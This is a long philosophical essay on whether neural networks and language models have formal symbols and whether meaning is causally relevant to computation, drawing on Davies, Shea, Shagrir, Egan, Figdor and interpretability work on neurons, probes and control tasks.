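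Other researchers still regard neurons as polysemantic. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, also from Anthropic, assume that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a method for separating the multiple meanings of neurons in three open models. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, because *NeuronScope* classifies a neuron by the texts that activate it, while Shone and Dunlap classify it by its effects. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons explain the image model AlexNet less well than the directions along which its activations vary most. However, AlexNet dates from 2012, and Cammarata's results suggest that architecture makes a large difference.

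The two sides may also be right about different parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs more compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, while each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons. An experiment by Arora and colleagues fits this suggestion. The groups of components they needed to explain verb agreement were about 100 times smaller when they measured neurons directly than when they measured the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already summed.

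### Whether single-purpose neurons bring the levels together

Chalmers classes a network with one concept per unit as symbolic. If most neurons have one main function, much of a language model seems to fit that description. The swap test would also be less convincing, since exchanging the codes for elephant and dog disrupts other representations only because the representations share units. If each animal had its own neurons, an engineer could exchange the codes and rewire those neurons without changing anything else.

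But a single neuron's function may be only part of a representation. Verb agreement took about 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' experiment, and the facts that Shone and Dunlap studied also depended on many neurons, even though those neurons were generally readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These neurons do many things besides representing one concept, so the count does not give the size of a single representation, but it does show that larger models do not come to rely on a handful of neurons at a time.

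A defender of the symbolic reading could say that the symbols are groups of neurons. When Arora and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing a given city, they found small sets of neurons that handled the step from city to state, and manipulating these sets changed the answer. Such a set would be a symbol if later layers treated it as a single unit, but it would still be a distributed representation if each neuron's contribution mattered separately. The separate contributions do seem to matter in verb agreement, where smaller groups of neurons preserved less of the model's preference.

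The findings challenge Chalmers's claim that units carry no meaning more than they challenge Smolensky's claim that their meanings are finer than everyday concepts. A neuron for the letters "iy" is much like the sound features in the past-tense network. The *Titanic* neuron is harder to reconcile with Smolensky's claim, because its meaning is close to that of an ordinary name.

Smolensky's central claim, though, is that no description in terms of concepts will be both complete and exact. A LISP program has such a description, since one can predict everything it does from its atoms without mentioning bits. Descriptions of neurons are not yet complete and exact. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. They then switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage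 from switching the neuron off that such a replacement could repair. Better descriptions may close the gap. If they never do, the remainder would be the part of the network's processing that Smolensky predicted would have exact laws only at the level of numbers.

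## The view that training gives a network its own formal symbols

A trained network could have formal symbols that no designer chose. Its activations would have to fall into kinds that correspond to meanings, and later layers would have to respond to the kind regardless of differences within it, just as a logic gate's output stays the same when its input voltage drifts slightly.

### Davies's three constraints

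In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies asked what it would take for a network to know a rule that nobody had written into it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies his answer to language models. An expert system has explicit knowledge, because it looks up statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. Other systems merely conform to a rule, meaning only that their outputs match what the rule would give. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupil shape, and its correct answers don't show which of these, if either, guides it. Davies's "tacit knowledge" lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. The system contains no written rule, but its internal causes are organised as the rule describes.

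Budding illustrates this with a toy network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". It correctly completes all its prompts, which include "The Brandenburg Gate is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". Davies sets three constraints on crediting such a network with more than conformity.

Semantic description requires the inputs and outputs to represent something. Words represent things by convention, so language models easily meet this requirement. The requirement also makes it possible to group prompts by meaning. For example, all prompts about the Eiffel Tower's location belong together, however they are phrased, because the same fact determines the correct answer.

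Causal systematicity is the main constraint. Where several inputs and outputs follow a common pattern, Davies asks whether the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in producing them. In 1991 Davies added that this mechanism must lead from input to output in accordance with the pattern, not just take part somewhere along the way. The last step of a language model, which turns a vector into scores, doesn't qualify as such a mechanism for answers about the Eiffel Tower, because it takes part in every other answer too.

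The third constraint, syntactic structure, is that inputs with the same meaning must share a property that determines how the system processes them. A mechanism inside a network, like the gates in Block's adder, needs a local sign to respond to. For prompts about the tower, the sign might be a pattern of activity that occurs with all these prompts and no others. Davies calls such a property syntactic. It is formal, since the mechanism responds to it without regard to meaning, but it also correlates with a meaning.

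Davies does not require the shared mechanism itself to mean anything. A network could therefore meet all three constraints even if only its inputs and outputs had meanings. Budding thinks the internal causes in language models can probably be interpreted too, but leaves this for further research.

### A shared cause and a memorised list

Two networks could give the same answers to every prompt in Budding's example and still work differently. In one, a single internal cause determines the answers to all prompts about the Eiffel Tower, and each other landmark has its own cause. The other has memorised its training sentences and has a separate path for each. Suppose an experimenter finds what makes each network answer "Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and changes it so that the answer becomes "Berlin".

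| Prompt | Answer with a shared cause | Answer with a memorised list |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in | Berlin | Berlin |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to | Berlin | Paris |
| The Sacré Coeur is located in the city of | Paris | Paris |
| The Brandenburg Gate is located in | Berlin | Berlin |

If the network's answers about the tower have a shared cause, the change spreads to the other prompt about the tower, whereas if they come from a memorised list, it affects only one sentence. The change should also be limited to the tower. If the network began to put the Sacré Coeur in Berlin as well, the experimenter would have altered something connected with the word "Paris", not with the tower.

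In 1970, the philosopher W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which of several unspoken rules of grammar guides a speaker if they all fit what the speaker says. Davies's account can answer this question because rules that fit the same behaviour can still predict different results when someone intervenes on the mechanism.

However, both prompts about the tower contain the words "Eiffel Tower", so a mechanism that responded only to those words would pass the test. Prompts that describe the tower without naming it would be a harder test.

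### Whether nearness can replace identity

Davies argued that networks with distributed representations do not qualify. He relied on Smolensky's observation that a network's pattern for coffee changes with the context. Davies reasoned that if no pattern is common to every input about coffee, these inputs share no syntactic property. Nothing then ensures that the same mechanism handles them all, so the network is not causally systematic.

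This argument has a gap, because patterns with no part in common can still share a property that affects what happens next. Suppose that two units have the activations (1, 3) for coffee in a cup, (2, 2) for coffee in a jar and (3, 1) for coffee with sugar. Neither unit has the same activation twice, but the two activations always add up to 4, so a unit in the next layer with a weight of 1 on each connection would receive the same total every time. This sum is the kind of property Davies was looking for. The directions that interpretability researchers study are weighted sums of this sort. A real network may or may not have one for coffee, but Smolensky's observation doesn't rule it out.

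Budding instead relaxes the constraint that inputs with similar meanings must share an identical property. On this proposal, the network only needs to map them to nearby regions of its vector space, because later layers will then process them similarly. Budding attributes this mapping to the embedding layer, which turns each word into a vector.

The embedding layer is probably the wrong place to look for a network's own symbols. Apart from any information about position, a token's first vector in a transformer depends only on the token, so every "coffee" starts with the same vector. This is the identity Davies wanted, but it is based on wording alone. "Bank" also starts with the same vector whether the sentence is about cheques or fishing. If the network groups words by what they mean in context, it must do so in later layers.

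Nearness also guarantees less than Budding needs. Take the AND gate with a threshold of 1.5. Totals of 1.49 and 1.51 are almost the same, yet the gate outputs 0 for one and 1 for the other. Totals of 0 and 1.49 are far apart, and the gate outputs 0 for both. The same holds for a whole layer. If it multiplies its input by a table of weights W, then the results for two inputs x and y differ by

Wx − Wy = W(x − y)

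Two nearby inputs can have very different effects if the weights magnify the direction in which they differ, and two distant inputs can have the same effect if the weights cancel that direction out. Nearness is also a matter of degree. A series of small steps could lead from the patterns for coffee through those for cocoa to those for soup, with no single step marking where one symbol ends and another begins.

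Two states therefore count as the same symbol because later layers process them alike, and their nearness is evidence of this. Budding also cites more direct evidence from experiments in which editing a stored fact changed a model's answers to paraphrases while mostly leaving other facts unchanged. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, since some edits failed to carry over and others affected unrelated answers.

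### Shea's clusters

The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes a way to draw boundaries between symbols. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), he argues that the vehicles of content in a trained network are clusters of states in its hidden layers, the layers between input and output. He returns to the question of vehicles in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007).

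Shea thinks earlier writers went wrong by treating each hidden unit as a basic vehicle. To say what a unit represented, they looked for something common to all the inputs that activated it, and often ended up with a strange list of alternatives. The method would even assign contents to the units of an untrained network with random weights. On Shea's view the symbols are clusters, which usually appear only as training proceeds, so a network starts with no symbols and acquires them.

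To find the clusters, a researcher treats the activations of a layer with *n* units as the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space. After training, the researcher fixes the weights, presents the training examples again, and plots a point for each example the network classifies correctly. The researcher then measures the distance between every pair of points and groups those that are close to one another and far from the rest.

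NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987, converts written text into speech sounds. Its output units coded features of how a speaker produces a sound, so each sound was a pattern over several units. When the researchers grouped the states of the hidden layer by distance, they found a broad division between vowels and consonants. Jeffrey Elman's 1990 network learned to predict the next word from arbitrary codes for words. Its hidden states separated nouns from verbs, and nouns for living things from other nouns. Nobody had specified these word classes in training, so its clusters are good candidates for symbols that a network acquired by itself.

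According to Shea, a cluster represents a property that its examples share, that distinguishes them from the examples in other clusters, and that is relevant to the network's task. Shea appeals to meaning to explain why trained networks often classify new inputs correctly. The activations for these inputs tend to fall into the existing clusters, and Shea attributes the success to a property that the old and new examples share, such as being a vowel. If an input lands in the vowel cluster but is not a vowel, the network has misrepresented it.

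Networks with different weights can have the same clusters. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell trained networks with between 1 and 10 hidden units to sort 627 colour samples into five colours. Among the networks with at least three hidden units, samples that were close together in one network were generally close together in the others. The test compared distances and did not look for clusters directly, but it suggests that the grouping can stay the same when the number of units changes, much as a numeral can be stored as a voltage in one machine and as a hole in a card in another.

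### Whether clusters are a syntax and have effects

Shea uses "syntax" in a modest sense, for a way of telling vehicles apart that reflects how the mechanism works and does not mention what they mean. Clusters meet this definition. Shea compares them to the digits in a computer that treats anything up to 1.4 volts as '0' and anything higher as '1'. Shea admits that the comparison is inexact, because later layers may respond to differences within a cluster. In that case, describing the network requires a finer level of syntax below the first.

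Clusters do not meet Pylyshyn's stricter requirement that symbols have parts that rules can rearrange. NETtalk's vowel cluster as a whole means roughly that the current sound is a vowel, but no part of it stands for the sound or for being a vowel. Shea's proposal could therefore give a network something like numerals, but not anything like "P and Q".

Some philosophers may also object that the method relies on the outside world too early. The researcher needs examples and a standard of correct classification before there are any clusters to find. Shea replies that the examples only help to show which regions matter, and that the researcher can then specify each region by its activations alone. This fits Crane's argument that meaning helps determine which properties are syntactic, even if meaning plays no part in the processing.

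Another objection is that clusters seem to have no effects of their own, because the exact pattern of activation already determines what the next layer does. Shea answers that the same puzzle arises for every description above the level of basic physics. The exact voltage in an adder determines what a gate does, but people still say that the gate output '1' because both inputs were '1'.

That answer works for the adder because the gate responds in the same way to 3.9 and 4.1 volts. An experimenter could test whether a cluster works similarly by moving an activation around inside it and then across its boundary. If the output changed only when the activation crossed the boundary, the cluster would explain the output better than the exact numbers, because most of their detail would make no difference. The AND gate example shows that this experiment is necessary, although Shea claims that nearby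 points must be treated similarly whatever the weights.

Shea worked out the theory for small networks that put each input into one category. A vector in a language model has to carry many pieces of information at once, for example that the subject is plural, the last word names furniture and the text is in English. Representing twenty independent yes-or-no properties would need 2²⁰ clusters, more than a million, but only twenty directions. If language models have symbols, they are more likely to be ranges of values along directions than clusters of whole vectors. The boundary experiment would also work for these ranges.

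### The look-up table objection

Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objects that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. A look-up table contains no common cause because it has a separate entry for every input, and Davies denies that distributed networks have common causes either. Schröder finds this classification counterintuitive. This is understandable, since a network, unlike a table, uses the same weights for many inputs and often gives correct answers for inputs it wasn't trained on.

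Schröder proposes changing the criterion and links the new version to the idea that one physical structure can underlie several dispositions. The structure of glass, for example, makes it both brittle and transparent. A network's weights might likewise underlie many abilities without containing a separate component for each. Schröder adds that an unwritten rule might be psychologically real even if it had no effects of its own.

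Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether distributed networks lack common causes. If some of them process all their coffee patterns through one weighted sum, Davies's criterion already separates them from tables. The objection is more troublesome for Budding's relaxed version. A table could store a vector for each training sentence and answer a new sentence by finding the nearest stored vector. It would group inputs by nearness and handle many paraphrases, but each entry would be separate. Changing one entry would alter the answers to the few sentences nearest to it, but not the answers to other prompts about the Eiffel Tower. Nearness does not exclude this table, so Budding has to rely on causal systematicity to exclude it.

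### Beliefs without separate parts

A better-known argument says that if minds are distributed networks, people have no beliefs. William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon published it in 1990. They held that common sense treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour. Alice, for instance, may want to send e-mail and also want to talk to her research assistant, and both are reasons for going to the office. Common sense allows that only one of these desires caused her to go. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the argument in four steps:

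1. A distributed network has no separate parts that represent single propositions.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition plays no causal role in what the network computes.
3. Common sense holds that particular beliefs do play causal roles.
4. So if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, common-sense psychology is false.

Egan rejects the second step, because a representation could have effects without being a separate part. Ramsey, Stich and Garon would have to show that distributed representations have no effects, and they do not try to. Egan mentions a very simple distributed network, built by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which one can add or remove a single representation even though it is spread over the network.

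Egan argues that beliefs could still be causes even if connectionist laws never referred to such representations. The causes that one science describes often have no special place in the science below it. A traffic jam, for example, can make people late for work, although no law of mechanics refers to traffic jams. Egan's own example, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, works less well because biochemists had traced the disease to a single change in the haemoglobin molecule decades before Egan wrote.

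Davies has a related argument about concepts. Someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried because Oscar is a bachelor, and draws the same conclusion about Elmer, uses their grasp of the concept of a bachelor both times. Davies takes common sense to imply that a single internal state explains both inferences. Davies holds that distributed networks have no such state, so a creature whose mind was such a network would have no beliefs. Egan replies that common sense includes no view about how brains realise concepts. Six-year-olds are already good at explaining people's actions by their beliefs, and there is no evidence that children of this age have any view about the underlying mechanism.

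Egan's reply is convincing as a defence of beliefs, but it does not help someone who thinks that networks have formal symbols. A symbol has to be something that later processing can respond to as a unit. If the representation of a fact were too scattered for that, it might still count as a belief, but it would not be a symbol. The first step of the argument therefore matters most here, and experiments can test it because it is a claim about how trained networks are built. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for the step from city to state, which is some evidence against the claim, although each set serves many questions and does not represent one proposition.

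The first step may also be true of a network's weights but false of its activations. Egan distinguishes beliefs a person holds all the time, which a network might store in its connections, from beliefs at work at a given moment, which would be patterns of activity. A network might have no separate place in its weights for the location of the Eiffel Tower and still produce the same recognisable state whenever a prompt depends on that location. Later layers could then classify that state by its form.

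## The view that meaning itself makes a causal difference

If later layers classify a state by its form, the form seems to determine what happens next. The worry is that meaning is epiphenomenal, accompanying the workings of a mind or machine without affecting them. This conflicts with how people explain one another's actions. Socrates stayed in prison because he believed it would be unjust to break the laws of Athens. If he had believed something else, he might have escaped, so the content of his belief seems to be part of the cause.

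### Block's paradox

In 1990 Block presented the worry as a paradox, which Figdor quotes. Three claims all seem true, yet they also seem incompatible:

1. The content of a thought is causally relevant to what the thinker does.
2. That content is the meaning of an internal representation.
3. Internal processors respond to the forms of representations, not to their meanings.

The third claim is a version of Fodor's formality condition. Figdor turns it into an argument by adding a premise that Block leaves unstated, that a representation has effects only through the properties the processors respond to. It follows that meaning has no effects.

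Figdor notices that this argument excludes every kind of meaning, even kinds that depend only on what is inside the thinker, such as a symbol's role in inference. Anyone who makes it must therefore explain why processors can respond to form but not to meaning. Figdor thinks the usual explanation is that meaning, unlike form, depends on the thinker's surroundings.

### Changing the meaning to see what happens

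Rescorla (2012), in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, builds on Block's discussion to develop a more troubling version of the worry, and answers it with an interventionist theory of causal relevance. On this theory, one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first, while holding suitable other factors fixed, would change the second. The position of a barometer's needle predicts storms but does not cause them, because moving the needle by hand does not bring on a storm.

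A property can pass this test even if no mechanism detects it. A lift's overload alarm detects weight, not the number of passengers, but the number of passengers is still relevant to whether it sounds, because one more person getting in can set it off. Meaning might likewise be relevant even if no processor detects it.

Rescorla goes further and rejects the common view that digital computation is the formal manipulation of syntax. In the 3:16 AM interview *Bayesian Models*, Rescorla calls the claim that computation responds to syntax but not to meaning "an ungrounded philosophical dogma". The philosopher Oron Shagrir puts Rescorla's position more cautiously, saying that computation mostly does not respond to meaning but could.

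The test's result for Block's adder depends on what the experimenter keeps fixed. Changing an input from 4 volts to 7 changes the number it stands for from one to zero, and the output changes too, so the number counts as relevant. But if the experimenter keeps the voltage fixed and changes the number by adopting the opposite reading, every output voltage stays the same.

James Woodward, who developed the best-known interventionist theory, argues that a fair test of whether a higher-level property has effects should not hold fixed the lower-level properties it depends on. A gas cannot change temperature while every molecule keeps its exact motion, so a test that required this would make temperature causally irrelevant to everything. If a state's meaning likewise cannot change unless its form does, holding the form fixed is an unreasonable requirement.

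But the test then counts too many properties as relevant. Suppose an engineer paints a red mark at 4 volts on the adder's voltmeter. Moving a wire away from the red-marked voltage changes the output, but the paint has nothing to do with it. We can show this by repainting the dial, which moves the mark without changing the voltage or the output. If two properties could never vary separately, both would pass the test, and it could not show which one mattered. Defenders of the view therefore need a further reason to think that meaning is like temperature and not like paint. One possible reason is that general laws of psychology, such as those linking beliefs and desires to actions, are about content.

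Reference to distant things is a harder case for them. It can vary while form stays the same, as in Fodor's baseball machine.

### One device and two computations

Shagrir's argument does not require meaning to affect any step of processing. It uses the device with three voltage levels that fits the description of more than one logic gate. The table shows what the device does if the middle level counts as 0 and if it counts as 1. Shagrir published a version of the argument in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001) and gives the fullest statement in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022).

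| Inputs | Output | Middle counts as 0 | Middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column is an AND gate and the fourth is an OR gate. Unlike Searle's wall, the device fits both descriptions for every possible input, and each description groups neighbouring voltages in an ordinary way.

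Larger machines can have the same ambiguity. A second device outputs high when exactly one input is high, low when both are low, and middle otherwise. It is an EXCLUSIVE-OR gate if middle counts as 0 and an OR gate if middle counts as 1. Together, the two devices form Block's adder if middle counts as 0 and a pair of OR gates if it counts as 1. Given one high and one low input, the first device outputs middle and the second outputs high. This output is '01', the correct sum of 1 and 0, if middle counts as 0, and '11' if it counts as 1.

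Shagrir argues from such cases in four steps:

1. A physical system can implement several formal structures at once.
2. Which of them counts as its computation can depend on the task it is performing.
3. Something must therefore select the structure that counts.
4. The contents of the system's states do at least part of the selecting.

Suppose the device is a sensor that sorts fruit. If low and middle both represent apples and high represents oranges, it computes AND. If middle represents oranges instead, it computes OR. The device's physical properties are consistent with both. Which one it computes depends only on which states share a content, so the computation would stay the same if green things replaced apples and red things replaced oranges.

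Shagrir also adapts a thought experiment from Davies, in which a component of a visual system works out depth from the differences between the two eyes' images, and a physically identical component in another creature works out a property of sounds. Both components implement the same structures, but if the two tasks depend on different ones, Shagrir holds that theories of vision and hearing would rightly describe the components as performing different computations.

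Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, apply this to Block's problem. They accept for the sake of argument that computation is not sensitive to content, but deny that this makes content causally irrelevant. Suppose a machine puts a fruit in the orange crate because its sensor computed OR. The sensor counts as computing OR rather than AND partly because its middle and high states both represent oranges. Content therefore helps explain the outcome, even though no gate detects it. Harbecke and Shagrir take no position on how such higher-level causes relate to physical ones.

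This argument is a good reply to the premise that only what processors respond to can matter. However, if only the content of the middle state changed, every voltage would stay the same and the fruit would end up in the same crate. The argument therefore makes content relevant to which explanation of the outcome is correct, but not to the outcome itself. Whether this amounts to causal relevance depends on whether a cause has to make a difference to what happens or only has to be part of the right causal explanation.

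### Answers that leave meaning out

Philosophers who favour a mechanistic account of computation reject the choice between AND and OR. Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo hold that the finer description, with three kinds of state, determines what the device computes.

Shagrir objects that this makes too many systems computationally different. Suppose a second fruit sensor has only two voltage levels and also sorts fruit by computing AND. Engineers would say that the two sensors perform the same computation, but under the finer description their computations differ. Coelho Mollo accepts this result because the three-level sensor can carry out more functions. Dewhurst concedes that, taken to its extreme, the view might imply that no two systems are computationally equivalent. This would be a serious problem for a theory of neural networks, because a description fine enough to settle every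 ambiguity would leave out what Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks had in common.

Piccinini, another mechanist, agrees that something outside the device selects the computation, but thinks it is the device's function, not its content. If the device controls an arm that moves only when the output is high, it computes AND. Shagrir replies that the ambiguity can return. Suppose the arm moves a long way when the output is high, a little when it is middle and not at all when it is low. The device computes AND if only the long movement counts as moving, and OR if the short one does too. A wider function that includes what the arm reaches might settle which one the device computes, but Shagrir says nobody has shown that it always would.

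Function and content may also favour different answers about which computation the device performs. Suppose middle and high both represent oranges, but the arm moves only for high. OR then explains how the device sorts fruit, while AND explains when the arm moves. Shagrir concludes that content selects the computation when the task is sorting. It seems simpler to say that the device performs both computations, and that which one is relevant depends on the effect being explained.

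Egan gives content an even smaller role, holding that the theory that describes a mechanism is mathematical. *How to Think about Mental Content* uses the example of a filter in David Marr's theory of vision. The filter calculates how light intensity changes across an image, and it would compute the same mathematical function in surroundings where light behaved differently. The brain may plan a reach by subtracting the position of the hand from the position of the target, and a sailor could use the same kind of subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure. The mathematics includes neither hands nor treasure, so Egan (2010), in *Computational models*, calls representational content a "gloss" on the computational description.

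In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir challenges this with a two-level gate that controls a robot arm. The gate outputs a high voltage if either input is high, and a low voltage otherwise. In one arrangement, high input voltages represent pressure on the arm's left and right sides, so a high output represents pressure on at least one side, and the gate computes OR. In another, low voltages represent pressure, so a low output represents pressure on both sides, and the same gate computes AND. Shagrir says that only OR explains the arm's movement in the first case, and only AND in the second.

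In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan replies that the differences between the two arrangements are causal. Once we have specified how the gate responds to each voltage and how voltages affect the arm, facts about representation determine nothing more. Those causal facts may support an interpretation in terms of pressure, but the interpretation explains nothing further.

Egan is right that a complete description of the wiring predicts every movement. But many theories of content hold that a voltage represents pressure because of causal facts like these. On those theories, Egan's description already includes the facts that content consists of. Shagrir similarly argues against Piccinini that if functional facts always selected the same computation as content did, they might be what content is. The remaining dispute is whether facts about wiring and surroundings amount to meaning or only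 make it convenient to talk about meaning.

Egan's position also assumes that researchers can identify vehicles independently of content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that vehicles are difficult to identify in neuroscience because it is deeply indeterminate what they are. Interpretability researchers face a similar difficulty when they choose between neurons and directions as the vehicles.

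### Structure that depends on surroundings

Figdor accepts that processors respond only to structure, but questions whether structure is independent of its surroundings. Chemists once thought that a molecule was a set of atoms joined by bonds, and that it would keep its shape even in an otherwise empty universe. Some theoretical chemists now argue that this conflicts with quantum mechanics, which treats identical nuclei as interchangeable. On their view, such nuclei have distinct positions in a molecule only because the molecule interacts with its environment. Figdor regards the question as open, and concludes that nobody can assume in advance that an inner symbol's structure is independent of its surroundings.

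Figdor answers the objection that internally identical structures must have the same effects by pointing to mirror-image molecules, whose atoms are connected in the same way but whose effects can differ. One form of ketamine is an anaesthetic, while its mirror image is a stimulant that can cause psychological disturbances. Figdor argues that whether a structure is left- or right-handed depends partly on the surrounding space. For example, sliding and turning the letters "b" and "d" on a page cannot make them coincide, but lifting one off the page and flipping it over can.

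The example of mirror-image molecules supports the claim that a property can depend on surroundings and still have effects. It is less convincing as a model of meaning, because the molecules behave differently even in the same place, whereas two identical marks in the baseball machine would behave the same way even if one referred to a real pitcher and the other to nobody. Figdor claims only that nothing rules out the possibility that the surroundings that determine structure also determine meaning.

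Figdor says that for neural networks, the argument depends on whether their structures count as the same or different by intrinsic properties alone. A language model's weights are numbers in a file, and they stay the same when someone copies the file to another computer. But researchers often classify a model's parts by their relation to something outside them, as when Cammarata calls a unit a neuron for the *Titanic*. As with brain areas, classifying parts this way does not change what the next step of processing receives.

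### Explaining an effect without producing it

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit give meaning a role in explanation without claiming that it produces effects. In one of their examples, someone boils water in a closed flask and the glass cracks. The impact of particular molecules broke the glass, but the temperature of the water made it almost certain that some molecules would hit hard enough to break it. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack, much as a computer program ensures a result without moving any electrons. Mentioning the temperature adds to the explanation because the flask would have cracked even if those particular molecules had missed.

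Content could work in the same way. Many different brain states could have kept Socrates in prison. His belief that escape was unjust, together with his desire to act justly, ensured that he was in one of them. Figdor counts Jackson and Pettit among those who give content a second-class causal status, but their account explains why mentioning someone's belief can be more informative than describing the exact state of their brain.

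In "The keys to the cabinet", many different vectors at "cabinet" might carry the information that the subject is plural. If nearly all of them raised the score of "are", the plural content would explain something that no single vector could. But a formal property shared by those vectors, such as a high value along a certain direction, would explain it too. The account shows why a general explanation can be better than a detailed one, but not that the general explanation has to mention meaning. The case for meaning would be stronger if a group of states had the same content and similar effects but no simple formal property in common.

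### Relabelling a network's internal states

Suppose an internal feature of an image model has three stable levels. The low and middle levels represent apples, and the high level represents oranges. Relabelling the levels changes their meanings without changing any weight or activation. All the positions imply that the network will still produce the same outputs for the same inputs. They differ on whether it still performs the same computation and on what explains the outputs.

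| Position | The meanings "apple" and "orange" change places | Only the middle level changes, from apples to oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Only form affects processing | Same computation | Same computation |
| Shagrir | Same computation, because the same levels still share a content | Can be a different computation, because different levels share a content |
| Egan | Same mathematical function, with a new gloss | Same mathematical function, with a new gloss |
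| Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo | Same three-level structure | Same three-level structure |
| Figdor | Possibly a different structure, if surroundings help to determine structure | Possibly a different structure, for the same reason |
| Jackson and Pettit | Same effects; content explains them only if it still ensures them | Same effects; the new grouping explains them only if it ensures them |

An interventionist such as Rescorla could object that rewriting a researcher's notes does not test meaning, because it changes only the notes. Changing the meaning might require new surroundings, such as a shop where the middle level regularly occurs with oranges.

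No experiment inside the network could detect a swap of the fruits' names, but regrouping the levels can yield a testable prediction about later processing. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base their account of implementing a computation on causal relations of this kind. If middle and high count as the same symbol, the boundary experiment for Shea's clusters applies, and only moves between that pair and low should affect later steps of the proposed computation. A network could fail this test for one grouping and pass it for another. Shagrir's device passes for both, so experiments on the device alone could not decide between AND and OR, and more than one algorithm may fit a trained network in the same way.

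## How to tell which internal features a network uses

Researchers must find a feature and show that later layers use it before they can test how those layers group its levels. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns two conditions from philosophical theories of representation into experiments on language models. The information condition requires a pattern of activations to carry information about a property, and the use condition requires the network to use that information to perform its task. Harding's third condition, that the pattern can misrepresent the property, concerns what the pattern is about.

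Millière and Buckner illustrate the conditions with the example of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. For "The keys to the cabinet ___", the task is to find the internal state that makes a model prefer "are" to "is".

### Probes and the information condition

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. To find the subject's number, they would run many sentence openings through the model, save the vector at the last word of each, and train the probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. A linear probe computes

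p(singular) = σ(θ · h + b)

where h is the saved vector, θ is a list of learned weights, b is a learned number, and σ converts any total into a probability. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences. These should include openings such as "The key to the cabinets", because otherwise a probe that detected only the number of the last noun could also score well.

Harding shows how a probe's loss puts a lower limit on the information in the activations. If half the subjects are plural, someone who knows nothing else about a sentence has one bit of uncertainty about whether its subject is plural. If the probe's average loss is 0.1 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.9 bits of information about this. A high loss proves much less, since the information may be there in a form the probe can't extract.

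A probe's low loss doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* compares a probe to a device that works out which block letters someone threw into a pond from the ripples. The ripples carry the information, but the pond does nothing with it. Similarly, if the weights of later layers cancelled the direction θ, the probe would work equally well, but the model's choice of verb would not depend on what the probe reads.

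### Control tasks

A probe may also learn part of the task itself. If the vector only identifies the word "keys", a powerful probe can memorise that "keys" is plural. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity to memorise using ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same in all contexts, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

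| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its score by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks more informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may be because it makes words easier to identify.

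*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked the least selective by this measure, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. This objection seems right, because each word always gets the same tag, so activations that identify the word help the probe learn the tags.

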